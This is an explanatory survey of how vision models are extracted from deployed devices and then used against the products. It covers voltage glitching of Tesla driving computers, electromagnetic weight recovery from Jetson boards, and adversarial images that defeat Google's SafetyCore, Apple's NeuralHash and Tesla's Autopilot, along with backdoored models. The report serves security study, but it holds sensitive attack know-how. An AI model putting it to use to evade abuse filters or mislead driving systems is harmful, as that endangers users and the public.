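A trusted execution environment offers stronger protection in principle, because the phone's owner cannot simply read its contents. Running a model inside it is difficult, though, because the protected memory is small and the graphics processor that makes models fast is usually outside. Sun and colleagues found that 54% of the apps with on-device models used the graphics processor, and concluded that running everything in the protected area was not practical.

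Researchers have since made progress on both problems. Some designs load a model into protected memory one slice at a time, and others extend the protection to the phone's AI accelerator. One system for language models lengthens the wait for the first word of an answer by 5% to 28%, a delay that would be acceptable for many products.

Other designs save memory by protecting only part of the model and handing the rest to the graphics processor in disguised form. This can fail when the developer built the product from a public model, which is common. Further training tends to leave most of the weights pointing in nearly the same direction as before, so an attack called ArrowMatch can recover a language model's disguised weights by comparing them with the public model's. The same idea might work on a vision model adapted from a public one.

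Few phone apps probably have any of this protection. Huang and colleagues note that phones still lack a widely adopted system that lets ordinary developers run their models in a trusted execution environment without special effort. A skilled attacker can therefore probably get the weights from most apps, though it may take anywhere from an hour to several weeks.

### Tesla's driving computers

A carmaker controls the car's whole computer, so it can protect a model more thoroughly than an app developer can. Tesla's driving computer checks a digital signature on each piece of software before running it. This stops an owner from installing a program that copies the protected files.

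Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin got past the check with voltage glitching. They lowered a chip's supply voltage very briefly as the chip was verifying a signature, which caused an error that made it accept software it should have rejected. They presented the attack in December 2023. Keysight (2024), a company that makes electronic test equipment, identifies the computer as HW3, the version Tesla introduced in 2019.

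The talk's abstract, published by CCC, the German hacker association that hosted it, reports that the attack let the team extract arbitrary code and user data, and obtain a key that the car uses to identify itself to Tesla. The abstract says the computer's security protects the machine-learning models from competitors, but it does not report that anyone recovered their weights. Full control of the main processor may well have put the weights within reach, but there is no public evidence that anyone extracted them from HW3.

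In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues later broke into HW4, the 2023 version, with much the same method. They had to remove more components from the circuit board, but found no new protection against glitching. On the one chip they measured, 292 of 60,083 attempts succeeded, or about one in 206. The equipment made 33 attempts a second, so one succeeded about every six seconds. Most of the effort therefore goes into preparing the board, which an attacker does once.

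HW4 protects the weights separately. The car downloads them encrypted, and the computer decrypts them only inside secure memory in its neural processor, the part of the chip that runs the models. The decrypted weights never leave that memory, so an intruder who controls the main processor cannot just copy them.

But the presentation slides list the key that encrypts the weights as something an attacker can extract. Someone with that key and the encrypted file could presumably decrypt the weights on another computer, bypassing the secure memory. Kühnapfel and colleagues warn that glitching threatens Tesla's weights in particular, but they don't show any recovered weights. The chip's root key, its most basic secret, seemed to be safe.

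Neither attack is a documented theft of Tesla's vision models. The second comes closer, despite targeting the better-protected computer, because the researchers identified the weight key as extractable. Both attacks required physical possession of the computer, expert soldering and detailed study of an undocumented chip. A competitor, a state or even a small university team could manage all of that. The researchers expect it to become harder for outsiders to analyse the system as protection improves.

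### Recovering weights from a chip's emissions

If a manufacturer locks both the file and the memory, an attacker can still try to infer the weights from the chip's emissions. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2025) did this in *BarraCUDA* with two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano. Manufacturers use the Jetson family in products such as drones and smart cameras.

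The method works because a chip does a long calculation in steps. It multiplies an input by a weight, adds the result to a running total, and repeats this for the next weight. Each new total changes some of the chip's stored bits, which slightly affects the radio waves nearby. The attacker records these waves while feeding in known images, then guesses a weight and predicts how the signal should vary from one image to the next. The guess whose predictions best match the recordings is probably right, and the attacker can then move on to the next weight.

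The signal is so faint that Horvath and colleagues needed up to 20 million recordings on the Jetson Nano, which stored its weights as 16-bit numbers, and up to 3 million on the Orin Nano, which used 8-bit ones. They also needed extensive access. They removed the heatsink to place a probe near the chip, knew the model's architecture in advance, and used an identical device to learn where the weights would appear in each recording.

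| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting recordings | 10 days | 1 day |
| Aligning recordings | 1–2 days | 1 day |
| Time per weight after that | about 6 minutes | about 5 minutes |
| Layers attacked | 2 | 1 |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |

The target was EfficientNet-B0, a compact image classifier with about 5 million weights, so even the better result covers only about 0.2% of the model. The researchers tested the attack on a network filled with random weights, not a trained product. The abstract's statement that the attack can recover parameters of real-world networks is true in the sense that EfficientNet-B0 is a real-world design, but the researchers did not recover a complete working model.

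At six minutes per weight, one machine would take about 57 years to extract 5 million weights. The work divides easily, so 1,000 machines could in theory finish in three weeks. Horvath and colleagues judged a full extraction to be beyond their own means but within those of a well-funded company or state. Even that judgement may be optimistic for 8-bit models, because in their deeper layers the chip combines four weights at a time. The attacker therefore has to test about 4 billion possible combinations instead of 256 values for a single weight. Choosing the input images carefully can simplify the problem, but the team had not shown that this works in deep layers.

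Recovering only some of a model's weights is of little use in a white-box attack. The gradient has to pass through every layer between the output and the image, so the weights of the first two layers are not enough to compute it. But those weights could help an attacker identify a public model that the product was built from, which might be more useful than the weights themselves.

Most published work on hardware attacks deals with easier targets than the chips in products that run large vision models. *Model Reverse Engineering Threats for Neural Network Hardware* (Potluri and Koushanfar, 2024) found that 64% of the studies it classified, counting both attacks and defences, concerned chips that perform one operation at a time. Products that run large vision models mostly use chips that perform many at once, which blurs the signal from any single weight. More recently, *Kraken* (2026) deals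 with electromagnetic attacks from near the chip and from farther away, while *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) argues that extracting weights from power measurements is harder than people think.

Manufacturers can shield a chip, add electrical noise or shuffle the order of its calculations. Shuffling and similar changes to the arithmetic slow the model down, which is a problem in a system that has to react quickly. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised its customers to prevent physical access to their devices. That advice works for servers in a locked room but is of little use to a company that sells cameras to the public, because any buyer has physical access to the camera.

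### Cameras and captured drones

No one seems to have surveyed cameras the way they have phone apps, so the share of cameras that store their models unencrypted is unknown. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that attackers can often physically reach smart cameras and similar devices, which have little protection against tampering. An attacker would try the storage and memory first and measure emissions only if both failed, which may not be necessary for a cheap camera.

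When a military drone crashes, the enemy can recover its hardware. In June 2025 Ukrainian forces shot down a new-series Shahed-136 attack drone over Sumy Oblast, and Ukraine's Defence Intelligence took it apart. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) reports that the drone contained an infrared camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer suited to AI and video processing. Investigators had already found the same computer in the V2U, a Russian drone that can search for and strike targets on its own.

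The published findings cover the parts and where they were made, but do not mention a recovered vision model. No public account appears to document anyone recovering one from a captured drone. This is weak evidence that it has not happened, because an intelligence service that had extracted an enemy's targeting model would have good reason to keep it secret.

A state that recovered a downed Shahed would be well placed to try to extract its model. The drone's computer belongs to the same family as the Orin Nano that Horvath and colleagues attacked, and the state could study the wreck in a laboratory for as long as it liked. If the drone's maker left the storage unencrypted, the examiners could copy the model without taking any measurements, as easily as from an unprotected phone app. A crash may destroy the storage, but an army that shoots down many drones of the same type needs only one whose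 storage survives.

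## What have researchers done to deployed vision systems with an extracted model?

Researchers have used extracted models to make Google's messaging app blur harmless pictures and to defeat the image-matching software that Apple built to find child abuse material. Another team extracted the software from a Tesla and fooled its cameras without calculating a gradient. Larger studies have attacked models from dozens of phone apps.

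### Google's SafetyCore

SafetyCore is an Android service that Google introduced in November 2024. It runs a model on the phone to detect sensitive images, such as nudity, for other apps. Google Messages was the first app to use it. If the model flags an incoming picture, Messages blurs it and shows a warning.

In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) found the model unencrypted among the service's files on a Pixel 6 phone. The file contained the architecture and weights but not the training loss, which they had to infer. The model takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and returns four scores. Some of the scores rose above 0.5 for explicit pictures, but none did for harmless ones. This suggested that the model makes four separate yes-or-no classifications. Engineers usually train such a model with binary cross-entropy, a loss that penalises errors in each classification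 separately.

The file stored each weight as an 8-bit whole number, which saves space but blocks the gradient calculation. Guyomard and colleagues used a conversion tool called REOM to turn the whole numbers back into ordinary ones:

w ≈ s · (q − z)

Here q is the stored number, and s and z are a scale and an offset from the same file. For example, if s is 0.02 and z is 128, a stored 150 becomes 0.44. The result only approximates the weights Google trained, but the researchers saw no significant difference between the converted model and the original.

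They then ran PGD on three harmless pictures to raise the model's scores, making changes too small for people to notice. When they sent the altered pictures to an Android phone, Google Messages blurred all three, so the attack worked on a live product from start to finish.

Letting an explicit picture through unblurred would be more serious than blurring a harmless one. Guyomard and colleagues write that the same method does this, but for ethical reasons they did not show an example. They are very probably right, since the attacker only has to lower the scores instead of raising them. This may take a slightly larger change, because all four scores must stay below 0.5 for an explicit picture to get through, while raising one above 0.5 is probably enough to get a harmless picture blurred.

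The paper gives no success rate, so it is unclear whether the three pictures were typical. The researchers made them exactly the size the model expects, so they were not resized, and saved them as PNG files, which preserve every pixel value. Saving them as JPEGs would have removed part of the change. Relying on these conditions would be a serious weakness in an attack on a camera, but the sender of a message can choose the file's size and format.

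All three authors work for Skyld AI, a French company that sells protection for models on devices, so they have a commercial interest in the result. The paper includes no response from Google. Because Android phones share the same model, a picture that fools one phone should fool any other with that version of SafetyCore. The picture might not fool a new version, and the attacker would then have to extract the new model and repeat the calculation.

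### Apple's NeuralHash

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photographs that people uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service, for known child sexual abuse material. The plan relied on NeuralHash, which reduces a picture to a hash, a 96-bit fingerprint. Two copies of a picture should get the same hash even if someone resized or compressed one. The phone would compare each photograph's hash with an encrypted list of hashes of illegal images.

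NeuralHash passes the picture through a network with 1.8 million learned parameters, which returns 128 numbers. It then multiplies these by a fixed matrix to get 96 numbers, and the signs of those numbers (positive or negative) form the hash.

People had copies of the network before the plan took effect. *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (Schneier on Security, 2021) noted that it was already in iOS 14.3, an iPhone operating system from the previous year. OSnews reported that the programmer Asuhariet Ygvar had published a working reconstruction, and that another programmer, Cory Cornelius, had used it to produce a collision, which is two different pictures with the same hash. According to *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), this took only hours.

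Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, tested how reliably such attacks work. They extracted the network and matrix from a Mac, and hashed 20,580 photographs of dogs to stand in for the secret list. For each of 10,000 other photographs, they picked the dog hash that was already closest and altered the photograph until its hash matched. They did this by lowering the following loss:

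L = (1/96) · Σ max( 0, −yᵢ · tᵢ )

Here yᵢ is the i-th of the 96 numbers, and tᵢ is the sign the attacker wants it to have, +1 or −1. A number with the right sign adds nothing to the loss, and one with the wrong sign adds more the further it is from zero. The researchers also penalised visible changes to the picture. They forced a collision for 90.81% of the photographs, after 1,190 steps on average. Most of the altered pictures had patches of discoloration, some of them conspicuous.

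Matching the closest of 20,580 hashes is easier than matching one chosen in advance. If the hashes behaved like random bits, the closest would differ from the photograph's own hash in about 29 bits, while a hash picked at random would differ in about 48. A forger with only a few target hashes would probably succeed less often or have to change the picture more.

Hiding a picture from NeuralHash was much easier. The researchers changed the hash of all 10,000 photographs, in about five steps on average, with almost no visible difference. In that test, only one bit had to change, which might not be enough if Apple also counted near matches. When they required more than half the bits to change, the attack still worked on every photograph and did little visible damage.

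A picture could be hidden from hash matching without the weights. Flipping a photograph left to right changed 29% of its hash bits on average, and the recipient can flip it back. With the extracted model, researchers could also hide a picture without visibly altering it and forge a match with a chosen hash.

Apple told the news site Motherboard that the extracted version was generic, not the final version for iCloud. 9to5Mac adds that Apple had never intended the algorithm to be secret. In a security review published that month, Apple (2021) described its safeguards against forged matches. Apple could view an account's matches only after they reached a threshold, initially about 30, and would then see only a reduced version of each image, such as a low-resolution copy. Its servers would check these copies with a second, independent hash, and a person would review any that still matched.

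These safeguards would have made it hard to frame someone. The attacker would need the hashes of illegal images, but the list on the phone is encrypted. Struppek and colleagues suggest that a criminal could get around this by hashing their own illegal material. The victim would also have to save about 30 forged pictures and upload them to iCloud, so the pictures could not look like abuse material, as the blog Educated Guesswork points out. The pictures would then have to fool the second hash, for which NeuralHash's weights provide no gradient, and finally a human reviewer.

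The same safeguards do almost nothing to catch hidden pictures, because a picture that produces no match never reaches the second hash or the reviewer. Educated Guesswork identified only one real countermeasure: keeping NeuralHash secret so that an attacker couldn't tell whether a change had worked. That would have conflicted with Apple's promise that outsiders could inspect the system.

Apple withdrew the plan after criticism over privacy and security, so nobody tested these attacks against the complete system. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* that NeuralHash is still on all Apple devices and that Apple has not said what it is now used for. A new version seems to have reached Macs in early 2024. Attacking it would require the new weights, which anyone with a Mac could presumably extract as before.

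### Tesla's Autopilot

Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese technology company Tencent, broke into the driving computer of a Tesla Model S and then studied its unencrypted software in detail, including the files that define the neural networks. The group describes this analysis in *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019).

Keen Lab did not calculate gradients from those files, because Tesla had converted the networks to 8-bit arithmetic and some layers existed only as compiled code for the graphics chip. The researchers instead treated the networks as a black box. They developed the attack on the wipers as a query attack, sending inputs to the target network and observing its output scores.

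Tesla's automatic wipers use a fisheye camera instead of a rain sensor. A small network processes the camera's picture and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the windscreen is to be wet. The researchers intercepted the pictures inside the computer, substituted their own and read the resulting score.

Each test took at least a second. A camera frame has about 1.2 million pixels, so computing a single gradient by testing each pixel separately would have taken at least two weeks. With usable weights, computing the gradient takes little longer than running the network a few times.

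The researchers used a less demanding method, particle swarm optimisation. It starts with 50 random patterns of noise and measures the score each one produces. Each pattern then moves towards a mixture of its own best version so far and the best version of any of the 50. After several rounds, the score for a picture of a dry windscreen had risen from 0.0113 to 0.8204, and the noise was barely visible. When they fed this picture to the car, the wipers started and ran very fast.

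That attack required control of the car's computer, and anyone with that much control could do worse. Keen Lab also steered the car with a gamepad. To attack from outside the car, the researchers placed a television where the fisheye camera could see it. Fine noise had little effect, probably because the camera could not resolve it, so they switched to Worley noise, a computer-generated texture that can resemble water or stone. They adjusted the pattern by showing it to the car and reading the score. The final picture had the same effect as sprinkling water on the windscreen.

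Keen Lab then tried to make the car miss a lane marking. Patches around a real line removed it from the car's display, but the researchers judged that the driver would notice the patches and concluded that the lane recognition was robust. They found it easier to add a lane. When they painted three small squares into a camera picture, the network detected a lane line. They then put three small stickers on the ground at an intersection. In Tesla's automatic steering mode, the car treated the stickers as a continuation of its lane and headed for the oncoming side of the road.

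The stickers were the most dangerous of these results and apparently needed the least computation, since Keen Lab doesn't describe using optimisation to design them. Access to the computer helped mainly because the researchers could see what the network had detected, which let them test ideas quickly. An attacker could copy the stickers without breaking into any car.

Tesla did not dispute the results in its reply, which Keen Lab published alongside the research. It said drivers would not encounter a television in front of the windscreen in real life, and that the automatic wiper setting was still a test version. As for the stickers, it said a driver can override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes at any time and should always be ready to do so. Tesla did not say how the car would behave if the driver were not paying attention.

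### Attacks on many apps at once

Many models on phones use the same 8-bit arithmetic that obstructed Keen Lab. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduced REOM, the tool later used on SafetyCore, to convert such models into a form that supports gradients. The team collected 244 TensorFlow Lite models from Android apps. Existing tools could convert only 16 of them, while REOM converted 226 (92.6%). The 18 that REOM could not convert contained custom or outdated operations with no standard equivalent, much like the private layers in Tesla's networks.

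Zhou and colleagues then compared two attackers on nine image classifiers. The white-box attacker used the converted model. The other found a similar public model, trained it further on suitable images and used it as a surrogate. This second attacker was fairly well informed, so the experiment probably understates how much the weights would help an attacker who otherwise knew nothing.

In the best-known result, the white-box attacker succeeded 89.03% of the time and the surrogate attacker 10.23%, although the surrogate attacker could make changes 100 times as large. These figures are for one of the nine models, a general classifier trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that PGD made each model misclassify. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

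| Model | White-box, size 0.01 | Surrogate, size 1.0 | White-box, size 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 89.0% | 10.2% | 99.7% |
| Plants | 72.3% | 41.4% | 99.9% |
| Cassava disease | 58.0% | 30.9% | 99.9% |
| Birds | 56.0% | 27.7% | 99.5% |
| Insects | 41.8% | 23.9% | 96.3% |
| Fruit | 2.9% | 4.0% | 99.6% |
| Skin cancer | 1.9% | 3.0% | 100% |
| Plant disease | 0.8% | 2.0% | 100% |
| Sign language | 0.6% | 12.4% | 100% |

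For the last four models, the surrogate attacker did better than the white-box attacker with the smaller change. A change of 0.01 may also be too small to deliver. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the picture has 150,528 of them, spreading that change evenly would move each value by less than a hundredth of the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, so saving the picture would erase it.

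In the fairer comparison, where both attackers were allowed a change of 1.0, the white-box attacker succeeded about 99% of the time on average and the surrogate attacker about 17%. The gap was even wider when the attacker had to produce one particular wrong label. The white-box attacker then succeeded between 72% and nearly 100% of the time, depending on the model, and the surrogate attacker at most 11%. Weights therefore matter most to an attacker who needs a specific mistake, such as making an app read a banknote as a more valuable one.

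An attacker can also use extracted weights without calculating gradients from them. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, successfully attacked all 10 Android apps they targeted by finding public models that closely resembled the apps' own. This works because many developers build their models by further training a public one.

Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, developed this into a more precise method. They first looked for a public model whose layers matched at least 80% of the app's model. They compared the weights layer by layer, taking identical weights as a sign that the developer had left a layer unchanged. They then trained a surrogate from the same public model the same way the developer had, but only to separate the class they wanted the app to miss from the class the app most often confused with it. They used this surrogate to compute the altered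 pictures.

The method succeeded on 38 of 53 apps (71.7%), but those 53 were a selected group. Huang and Chen found 394 apps with TensorFlow Lite models, set aside 280 that used only Google's standard vision software, and could match 53 of the remaining 114 to a public model. The method therefore succeeded on a third of the 114. Some attacks failed because the app had no file listing its labels, and others because the researchers could not find enough pictures of a rare subject, such as prostate cancer, so the failures had little to do with how well the models resisted attack.

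An app counted as a success if altered pictures could fool it without people noticing the change, so 71.7% is not the chance that any one picture works. That chance varied widely among the three apps they describe in detail:

| App | Altered pictures that fooled it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer recognition | 47 of 50 | a melanoma classified as healthy skin |
| Traffic sign recognition | 38 of 50 | a stop sign read as a speed limit |
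| Banknote recognition | 28 of 50 | a 500-rupee note read as 2,000 rupees |

In tests on models the researchers had trained themselves, the method fooled the models with 24% of the pictures in one set of everyday objects, about half of the flower pictures and 78% of the traffic sign pictures. Huang and Chen chose this indirect route because they thought TensorFlow Lite models could not be reliably converted back. With REOM, an attacker can now usually calculate the gradient from the app's own weights, and Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that this works far better.

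### Who controls the picture?

In all the app studies, the researchers fed altered pictures to the models, which a real attacker may have no way to do. Huang, Zheng and colleagues make this their main objection to such attacks in their 2026 overview of phone models. The person holding the phone normally decides what it photographs, so an attacker who has the weights still has to get an altered picture into the app. Huang, Zheng and colleagues call the available ways of doing so impracticable and detectable.

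How much this matters depends on who supplies the picture and whether that person wants a wrong answer.

| System | Who supplies the picture | Can an attacker get an altered one in? |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyCore | the sender of a message | yes, by sending it |
| NeuralHash, hiding a picture | the account holder, who is the attacker | yes, by uploading it |
| NeuralHash, framing someone | the victim, from pictures the attacker sent | only if the victim saves and uploads them |
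| Skin cancer app | the patient | rarely |
| Banknote app | a user photographing cash | only by altering the banknote |
| Traffic sign app and Autopilot | a camera facing the road | only by changing the scene |

The objection is strongest for the skin cancer app, which Huang and Chen fooled most often. A patient who photographs a mole wants a correct answer, and a stranger has no obvious way to alter the photograph before the app analyses it. A patient might want to deceive somebody else, such as an insurer, but that would work only if the insurer trusted the app's result.

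The claim that such attacks are impractical is wrong for content filters. These filters screen pictures from people who may want to get past them, so the likely attacker controls the file. Google Messages blurred the altered pictures even though the recipient did nothing unusual and nobody modified the phone.

Face recognition and road cameras fall between these extremes, because an attacker can change only the scene in front of the camera. But the attacker may own the phone when the check for a live face runs in a phone app, as many do. An attacker who controls the phone could try to replace the camera's picture with a file, which would turn a physical attack back into a digital one.

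A successful attack may also do little harm. Apple's security review considers an attack in which someone sends a child a harmless picture altered to set off the nudity filter in Apple's Messages app. The child would see a warning and, after continuing, the picture. If the child were under 13, the parents might get a notification, but they could look at the picture and see that it was harmless. The review does not discuss explicit pictures altered to get past the filter.

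### Reconstructing images and altering the model

Someone with a model's weights can also try to learn what its training images looked like, which is called model inversion. The attacker starts with a blank or random picture and uses the gradient to adjust it until the model assigns it a particular label with high confidence, hoping the result will resemble the training images for that label.

Guyomard and colleagues tried this on SafetyCore and failed because the calculation quickly collapsed. They suggest that the training images for each label were probably too varied for a single picture to represent, and that the labels may overlap. By the same reasoning, inversion should work better on a face-recognition model with a separate label for each person, since all the images for a label show the same face.

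Attackers can also use an extracted model to learn about its users' pictures. Struppek and colleagues ran NeuralHash on 732,000 labelled photographs, then trained a second network to predict a photograph's category from its hash alone. It picked the right one of 1,000 categories 4.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. For pictures of websites, it was right about half the time. A single hash therefore reveals little, but someone with thousands of hashes from the same phone might learn what kinds of pictures its owner keeps.

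Attackers can do more if they can change the model as well as read it. Huang, Zheng and colleagues describe several ways to change a model. DeepPayload adds a branch that detects a chosen trigger, such as a mark on a traffic sign, and changes the model's output when the trigger appears. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary testing may not reveal the change. TYPHON rewrites selected weights without retraining, either to make the model less accurate or to create a similar trigger. The main difficulty with TYPHON is finding the few weights that matter and changing them without spoiling the model's other outputs.

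All of this requires write access to the victim's copy of the model, since changing the model on one's own phone does not affect anyone else's. An attacker could put the altered model in a copy of the app and persuade people to install it, or replace the original on the server from which the company distributes it. Replacing the original is realistic when a company leaves its registry open to uploads. Replacing the model in Apple's nudity filter is much harder, because it is part of the operating system, which Apple signs.

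Altering one's own copy of a model can still be useful when someone else relies on its output. If a bank relies on a customer's phone to check that the camera saw a live face, a fraudster could alter the model on their own phone so that it always reports a live face. This attack would not need an adversarial example, so making the model more resistant to altered pictures would not stop it. The bank would have to check the face on its own servers or verify that the phone was running the original app.

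## How much does knowing the training data help an attacker?

An attacker who has a model's training data but not its weights must train a surrogate and hope that attacks made on it transfer to the original model. The attacker could train a surrogate on similar images instead, so the benefit of having the data is the difference between the two results. Measuring that difference requires an experiment that changes only the surrogate's training images. Few researchers have run one, and the differences they found range from almost nothing to about 19 percentage points.

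### RAND's experiment

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues at RAND separately varied what the attacker knew about the weights, architecture and training data. They trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 32-by-32-pixel pictures of ten kinds of subject, such as cars, dogs and ships. The classifier labelled 73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

Five attackers then used FGSM, the one-step attack, on 10,000 pictures that were not in the classifier's training data. All five could change every pixel. Those who lacked the architecture guessed it incorrectly, and those who lacked the data trained on a substitute dataset.

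| What the attacker had | Accuracy lost (points) | Accuracy left | Share of the white-box damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, architecture and data | 65 | 8% | 100% |
| Architecture and data | 63 | 10% | 97% |
| Data only | 57 | 16% | 88% |
| Architecture only | 58 | 15% | 89% |
| None of these | 55 | 18% | 85% |
| None of these, with blurred substitute data | 53 | 20% | 82% |

All the secret information together gave an attacker 10 points, the difference between 18% and 8%. Knowing the training data added 2 points for an attacker who didn't know the architecture and 5 for one who did. Knowing the architecture added slightly more, 3 points without the data and 6 with it. An attacker who already had both gained only 2 more points from the weights.

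A stolen weights file usually comes with the architecture, so an attacker who already had the data would gain 8 points from stealing the model. An attacker starting with nothing would gain 2 points from a data leak and 10 from a model leak.

These differences would matter little to the operator. With ten equally common subjects, random guessing gets 10% right, so even the least informed attacker left the classifier nearly useless. Zhang and colleagues consider accuracies of 8% and 18% both low enough to disrupt a military operation.

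In a repeat of the attack that used no inside knowledge, the surrogate was trained on heavily blurred pictures, as if the attacker had a worse camera. The classifier kept 20% accuracy instead of 18%, so blurring weakened the attack by 2 percentage points. This test changed only the quality of the pictures, so it doesn't show how the attack would perform if the attacker's pictures showed different vehicles or a different landscape.

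### Why substitute pictures work

A small change δ to an image raises the target's loss by about δ · ∇ℓ, where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the target's loss. An attacker without the weights has to use the surrogate's gradient, ∇ℓ̂, instead. If the overall size of the change is limited to ε, the attacker's best choice is to move a distance ε in the direction of ∇ℓ̂. This raises the target's loss by ε(∇ℓ̂ · ∇ℓ)/‖∇ℓ̂‖, while the target's own gradient would raise it by ε‖∇ℓ‖. Dividing the first by the second gives:

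R = (∇ℓ̂ · ∇ℓ) / (‖∇ℓ̂‖ ‖∇ℓ‖)

R is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which Demontis and colleagues call gradient alignment. Under this approximation, training data help an attacker only by raising R, so the original pictures add almost nothing if substitute pictures give almost the same R.

Demontis and colleagues tested the measure, R, on handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained each target on 5,900 digits and each surrogate on 5,900 different ones, and repeated this with ten random splits. When R was higher, the surrogate's attack looked more like the white-box attack and did closer to the same damage. An attacker cannot calculate R without the target's weights, but a developer can use it to check how closely a likely surrogate matches a product.

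They also measured how much a surrogate's loss on an attacked picture varies with the sample of pictures used to train it:

V = E[ℓ̂²] − E[ℓ̂]²

Here E is the average over different training sets of the same kind. When V is small, it hardly matters which of these training sets the attacker has. V was lower for surrogates trained with a strong penalty on complexity, and attacks made on those surrogates also transferred better. An attacker without the original data can therefore make up for some of the disadvantage by training the surrogate with such a penalty.

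The models were small, and every surrogate was trained on different images than its target. The study therefore explains why substitutes can work, but doesn't measure how much more the exact training set would have helped.

### How far RAND's result carries

Zhang and colleagues suggest that their least informed attacker may have done so well because CIFAR-10 is very uniform, which makes it easy to train a near-copy of the target. The substitute pictures apparently came from CIFAR-10 too. If so, the 2 points measure how much an attacker gains from having the exact training pictures instead of others from the same collection. A private set of thermal images, for example, would be harder to imitate, so having it could help an attacker much more.

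The attacker's guess at the architecture may also have been only slightly wrong. In the main text, the target has 64 hidden layers and the surrogate has 32, but a note describes a three-layer network, so the numbers probably refer to layer width. If so, the attacker guessed the right kind of network but the wrong size.

The smallest differences may also be partly due to chance. With 10,000 test pictures, the choice of pictures would typically shift a comparison by about half a point. But two surrogates trained on the same data from different random starting values can vary by more than that, and the study reports no repeated runs. Zhang and colleagues call the advantage from such information minor in their experiment and expect it to vary from case to case.

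How much knowing the training data helps probably depends most on how far the attacker may alter the image, a limit the studies don't state. Larger changes can make up for a surrogate model that poorly matches the target, so under a generous limit attackers succeed whether or not they know the training data, and knowing it appears to help very little. Under a tight limit, only the attacker who knows the data succeeds.

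A tight limit on how much the attack could change each image may explain why Zhou and colleagues found a much larger gap than RAND did. In their tests on models from phone apps, success fell from about 99% with the weights to 17% without them. Spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the largest change they allowed would move each value by about two thirds of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record.

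FGSM is also a weak attack, and a more skilled attacker can do much more with the same data. *Training Meta-Surrogate Model for Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Qin, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) assumes an attacker who has CIFAR-10 but doesn't know the target's architecture. The attacker trains eight ordinary models on the data, then trains a ninth solely to be a good surrogate, adjusting its weights so that pictures altered to fool it also fool the other eight.

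The test used five normally trained targets with other architectures and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 15 steps out of 255. Ordinary PGD succeeded on 49% to 64% of the pictures, depending on the target, while PGD on the special surrogate succeeded on 91% to 98%. With a limit of 8 steps, PGD on the special surrogate succeeded on only 58% to 80%.

RAND's CIFAR-10 experiment did not include targeted attacks, in which the attacker needs one particular wrong answer. Qin and colleagues' special surrogate succeeded at these 48% to 70% of the time at the larger limit, so an attacker with only the data can often choose the mistake. They did not test an attacker who lacked the data, so their results don't show how much of this success depends on the leak.

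### Detectors of faked images

Researchers have run larger experiments on software that detects faked or AI-generated pictures. For the most systematic of these, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors, one for every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. Pretraining is a first round of training on a large general collection, here either ordinary photographs or faces. Four of the training sets each contained one kind of fake, such as swapped or edited faces, and the fifth combined all four.

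The researchers used each detector to alter 2,000 fake images, changing each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255, to make them pass as real on the other 59 detectors. They used AutoAttack, which combines several standard attacks, and CW-EOT, which looks for a change that still works after small random rotations, shifts and noise. To isolate each factor, they compared pairs of detectors that differed in that factor but matched in the others.

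Under CW-EOT, sharing the target's training data raised the success rate by 19 percentage points, a large effect given that the average success rate was only 19.5%. Under AutoAttack, which succeeded 7.2% of the time on average, sharing the target's architecture mattered most and added 22 points. How much the data helps an attacker therefore depends on the attack as well as the target.

This effect is much larger than RAND's, probably mainly because the substitute data were less similar to the originals. A surrogate trained to detect edited faces may rely on different details than a detector of swapped faces does. RAND's substitutes showed the same ten subjects as the originals.

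Sharing the target model's pretraining helped the attack by 21 points under CW-EOT, slightly more than sharing its training data. Developers often start from a public pretrained model, so an attacker may be able to guess the pretraining without a leak.

An attacker can also make up for missing data by trying many surrogates. Mamede and colleagues excluded every surrogate that had the target's architecture or its complete set of training fakes, then counted an attack as successful if any remaining surrogate fooled the target. The success rate was 64.5%, but each picture got 60 to 80 attempts, counting both attacks, so this is an upper limit for an attacker who gets only one try. Someone who can keep uploading new versions of a picture might come close to that rate.

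In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) compared white-box attackers with attackers who had the target's training data but used a different architecture. They trained five detectors on FaceForensics++, a public collection of real and faked videos, and let attackers change each pixel value by at most 9 on a scale of 0 to 255. FPBA, the third attack in the table, also alters the picture's frequency patterns, which some detectors examine.

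| Attack | White-box | Same data, different architecture | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 89.8% | 9.8 points |
| FGSM | 71.7% | 56.5% | 15.2 points |
| FPBA | 85.8% | 59.9% | 25.9 points |

The gap is wider for FGSM than for PGD, so RAND did not necessarily understate the value of inside knowledge by choosing a weak attack.

Serrano and colleagues also conclude that attackers don't need access to the defender's data distribution, but their experiment does not support this, because the attacker had the target's training data in every test. In the "cross-dataset" tests, the surrogate and the target were both trained on FaceForensics++, and only the attacked images came from a second collection.

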